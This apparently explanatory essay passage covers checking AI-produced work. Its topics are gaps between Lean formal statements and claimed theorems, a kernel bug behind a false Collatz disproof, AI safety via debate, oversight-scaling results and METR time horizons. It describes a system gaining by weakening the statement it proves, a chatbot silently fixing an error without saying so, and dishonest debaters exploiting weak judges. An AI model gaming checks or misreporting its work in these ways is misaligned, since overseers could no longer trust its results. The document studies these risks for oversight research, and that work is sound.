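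For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The Xena post gives no reason to expect the other formal statements to be wrong, but says that for many of the papers nobody had yet checked them.

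Checking that a formal statement is the intended one can take a lot of work. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof takes thousands of pages. To check the formal statement, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. The proof is evidence for this because an accidental slip in a definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But the evidence is weaker if the system that writes the definitions is also rewarded for finishing the proof, because it could then gain by making the statement easier to prove.

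Mismatches are common even where nobody has a motive to cheat. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind the claims on a personal website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) notes that people were still finding errors and unprovable theorems in miniF2F, a standard test of automated theorem proving, four years after its release. No system can get a perfect score on a test that contains unprovable theorems.

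A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. They also found that a written estimate in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow needs four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean version needs five.

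These differences matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the written estimate in another proof, because the kernel has checked only the weaker estimate. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them, since Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it.

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). An unrelated bug let it past a week-old version of the main independent checker. Lean's developers released a fix within days. Users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent under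 close human supervision. Errors in the kernel are therefore becoming less likely, but a kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended.

### Tests, and tasks without a checker

The same problem is more familiar in software. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list and defines success as returning a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this definition, so the engineer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

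With the full definition, a formal proof covers every possible list, not just the ones someone tested. If a program passes 300 tests on randomly chosen inputs, the engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of such inputs. This guarantee doesn't depend on how well the engineer can program, but it covers only inputs that resemble the tests, and it stops applying if the learner has adapted to the tests.

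Many tasks still need a judge because no one has a complete definition of success for them. Even in mathematics, a proof can be correct and still be hard to learn from. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited mathematicians to help improve OpenAI's manuscripts because the write-ups can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. Lean can't test whether an explanation is clear. In the kitchen, a camera can count clean dishes but can't detect slow wear on the glaze.

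### Debate before a limited judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to help the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person decides who won, and each system learns to win. Suppose one system argues that a new arrangement cleans every dish, and the other replies that the spray can't reach the blue bowl. The judge then only has to check that bowl. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, which would make honest argument the winning strategy.

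Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can decide any problem that a computer could solve with a limited amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. But the honest debater might also need that much time, which no real system has.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, removes this requirement for a large class of questions. It assumes that people can describe a procedure that would reach the right answer, although it has too many steps for them to carry out. Suppose a household wants to know whether a detergent damages glaze. The procedure goes through 10,000 laboratory reports, asks a person one question about each and counts the answers. The simplest form of the debate then works as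 follows:

1. Debater A writes out the whole procedure, including the answer that it predicts a person would give about each report.
2. Debater B names one entry that it considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that one report and answers the question about it. If A's entry is wrong, B wins. Otherwise A wins.

If A is honest, B has no wrong entry to point to. If A's final answer is false, at least one entry must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by working through the reports itself. The honest side wins in both cases. It needs little more computation than running the procedure takes, no matter how much its opponent has, and the judge reads one report instead of 10,000.

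People don't always give the same answer, so the full theorem also covers judgements that involve chance. A then states the probability that a person would answer "yes", and if B disputes it, the judge answers the question repeatedly. The number of answers needed depends on how sensitive the result is to small errors. If shifting every probability by one percentage point can shift the final probability by up to K points, A can change the outcome by misstating probabilities by around 1/K. Detecting an error of that size takes on the order of K² answers. That is about 100 answers if K is 10, but 10,000 if K is 100, which saves the judge no work compared with reading all the reports.

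The comparator is the answer that people would reach if they had time to follow their own procedure. The proof doesn't limit how capable the debaters are, but it requires the judge to be right, at least on average, about any single step. It also requires the procedure to lead to the truth. If everyone who reads the laboratory reports overlooks the same sign of wear, an honest debater will correctly predict this, and the debate will confirm the mistake.

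### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Many arguments don't come with a procedure that the honest debater can run. A dishonest debater might support a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater may be able to tell which, even if the opponent knows that the conclusion is false. Beth Barnes described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020).

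Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They give the debaters different roles:

1. The prover supports its claim with several smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on the chosen claim until they reach one that the judge can settle directly.

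The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%, and if it treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover can't gain by choosing a claim and arguing that 99% is too low, because it doesn't know which claim is false either, and 99% is right on average.

But the same tactic works against an honest prover. If all 100 claims are true, the estimator can still give each one 99% and reduce the conclusion's probability to 37%. Each estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover gains little by challenging any of them. The theorem therefore assumes stability, which means that a true conclusion has some supporting argument that still holds up when the probabilities change slightly. For example, a conclusion that needs only 90 of the 100 claims to be true is still more than 99.99% likely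 when each claim has a probability of 99%.

Under this assumption, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The assumption is plausible when many separate pieces of evidence support a conclusion. It is much less plausible for a long mathematical proof in which every line is essential, because small doubts about each line add up to a large doubt about the theorem. A proof checker handles such proofs well, but many other arguments, such as a long plan in which every stage has to succeed, are equally fragile and have no checker.

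### How well weaker judges do in practice

Debate helps most in experiments when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that the judges couldn't read but the debaters could quote. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one, and human judges did so 88% and 60% of the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found a benefit when the judge couldn't see the text, but mixed results on tasks where the judge had all the information. Debaters can quote facts that the judge is missing, but this doesn't always enable the judge to follow a difficult argument.

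Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it. They treated oversight as a game between the two and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. For each game, they related a model's rating to its general ability. The rating is flat for models too weak to play properly, rises over a middle range and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

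They also analysed chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps make each check easier, but every check in the chain has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's task is easier than the evader's by the equivalent of 400 points, and the total gap in ability is also 400 points. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together. With four steps, the success rate for the whole chain falls to 52%.

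For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates for chains of oversight:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception | 13.5% |
| Finding flaws deliberately hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate does much better than the others, but its judge is right about half the time, whereas in the theorems the honest side wins against a far more powerful opponent. The figures depend on curves fitted to four games, so they are weak evidence about any other task. They are better evidence that the kind of task matters a great deal, since success rates at the same gap differ by a factor of five.

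More recent evidence on AI help for human judges is encouraging in cases where the AI's answer is easy to check. When Bastounis and colleagues suspected a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work, they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra, an OpenAI model, to look for one. In under three and a half minutes, it identified the page of the manuscript and the lines of code where four derivatives became five. A mathematician could confirm this without reading the rest of the proof. However, they had told the model which lemma to examine, which made the task easier than searching the whole proof.

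AI judges are less reliable when there is nothing to look up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Debate training would need a huge number of verdicts, and most would probably have to come from AI judges. If those judges are worse than people at recognising a good argument, the debaters will learn to persuade the weaker judge.

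### Measuring ability in human hours

Even the best-known measure of AI progress depends on human performance. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests how often a model completes each one. As Kwa, West and colleagues described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR fits a curve to these results and reports the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. One way to write the curve is

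P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a skilled person takes, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It has grown from around an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for current public models. They also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

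Part of the difficulty is that comparison with humans takes so much time. If the horizon keeps doubling at this rate, it will reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing five people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take about 34 years of full-time work. Newsroom America reports that METR's update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Estimating takes much less work than timing people, but it adds another source of error to the scale.

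The curve is also unreliable beyond the longest task. Suppose the longest task takes a person 32 hours and a model completes 80% of tasks of that length. The model's horizon is then 128 hours if β is 1 and 64 hours if β is 2. Testing the model on harder tasks is the only way to tell which figure is right.

Some achievements can't be measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. No one had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4 before the model did, so there is no human time to measure. A computer can check such a proof, but the check doesn't show how many hours a person would have needed.

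METR has also added more open-ended tasks, which need human judgement for a different reason. In one task, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The staff are experts in this work, so the designs were probably poor. If models become better than the staff at designing evaluations, a low score will be harder to interpret, because the staff might reject a good design they don't understand.
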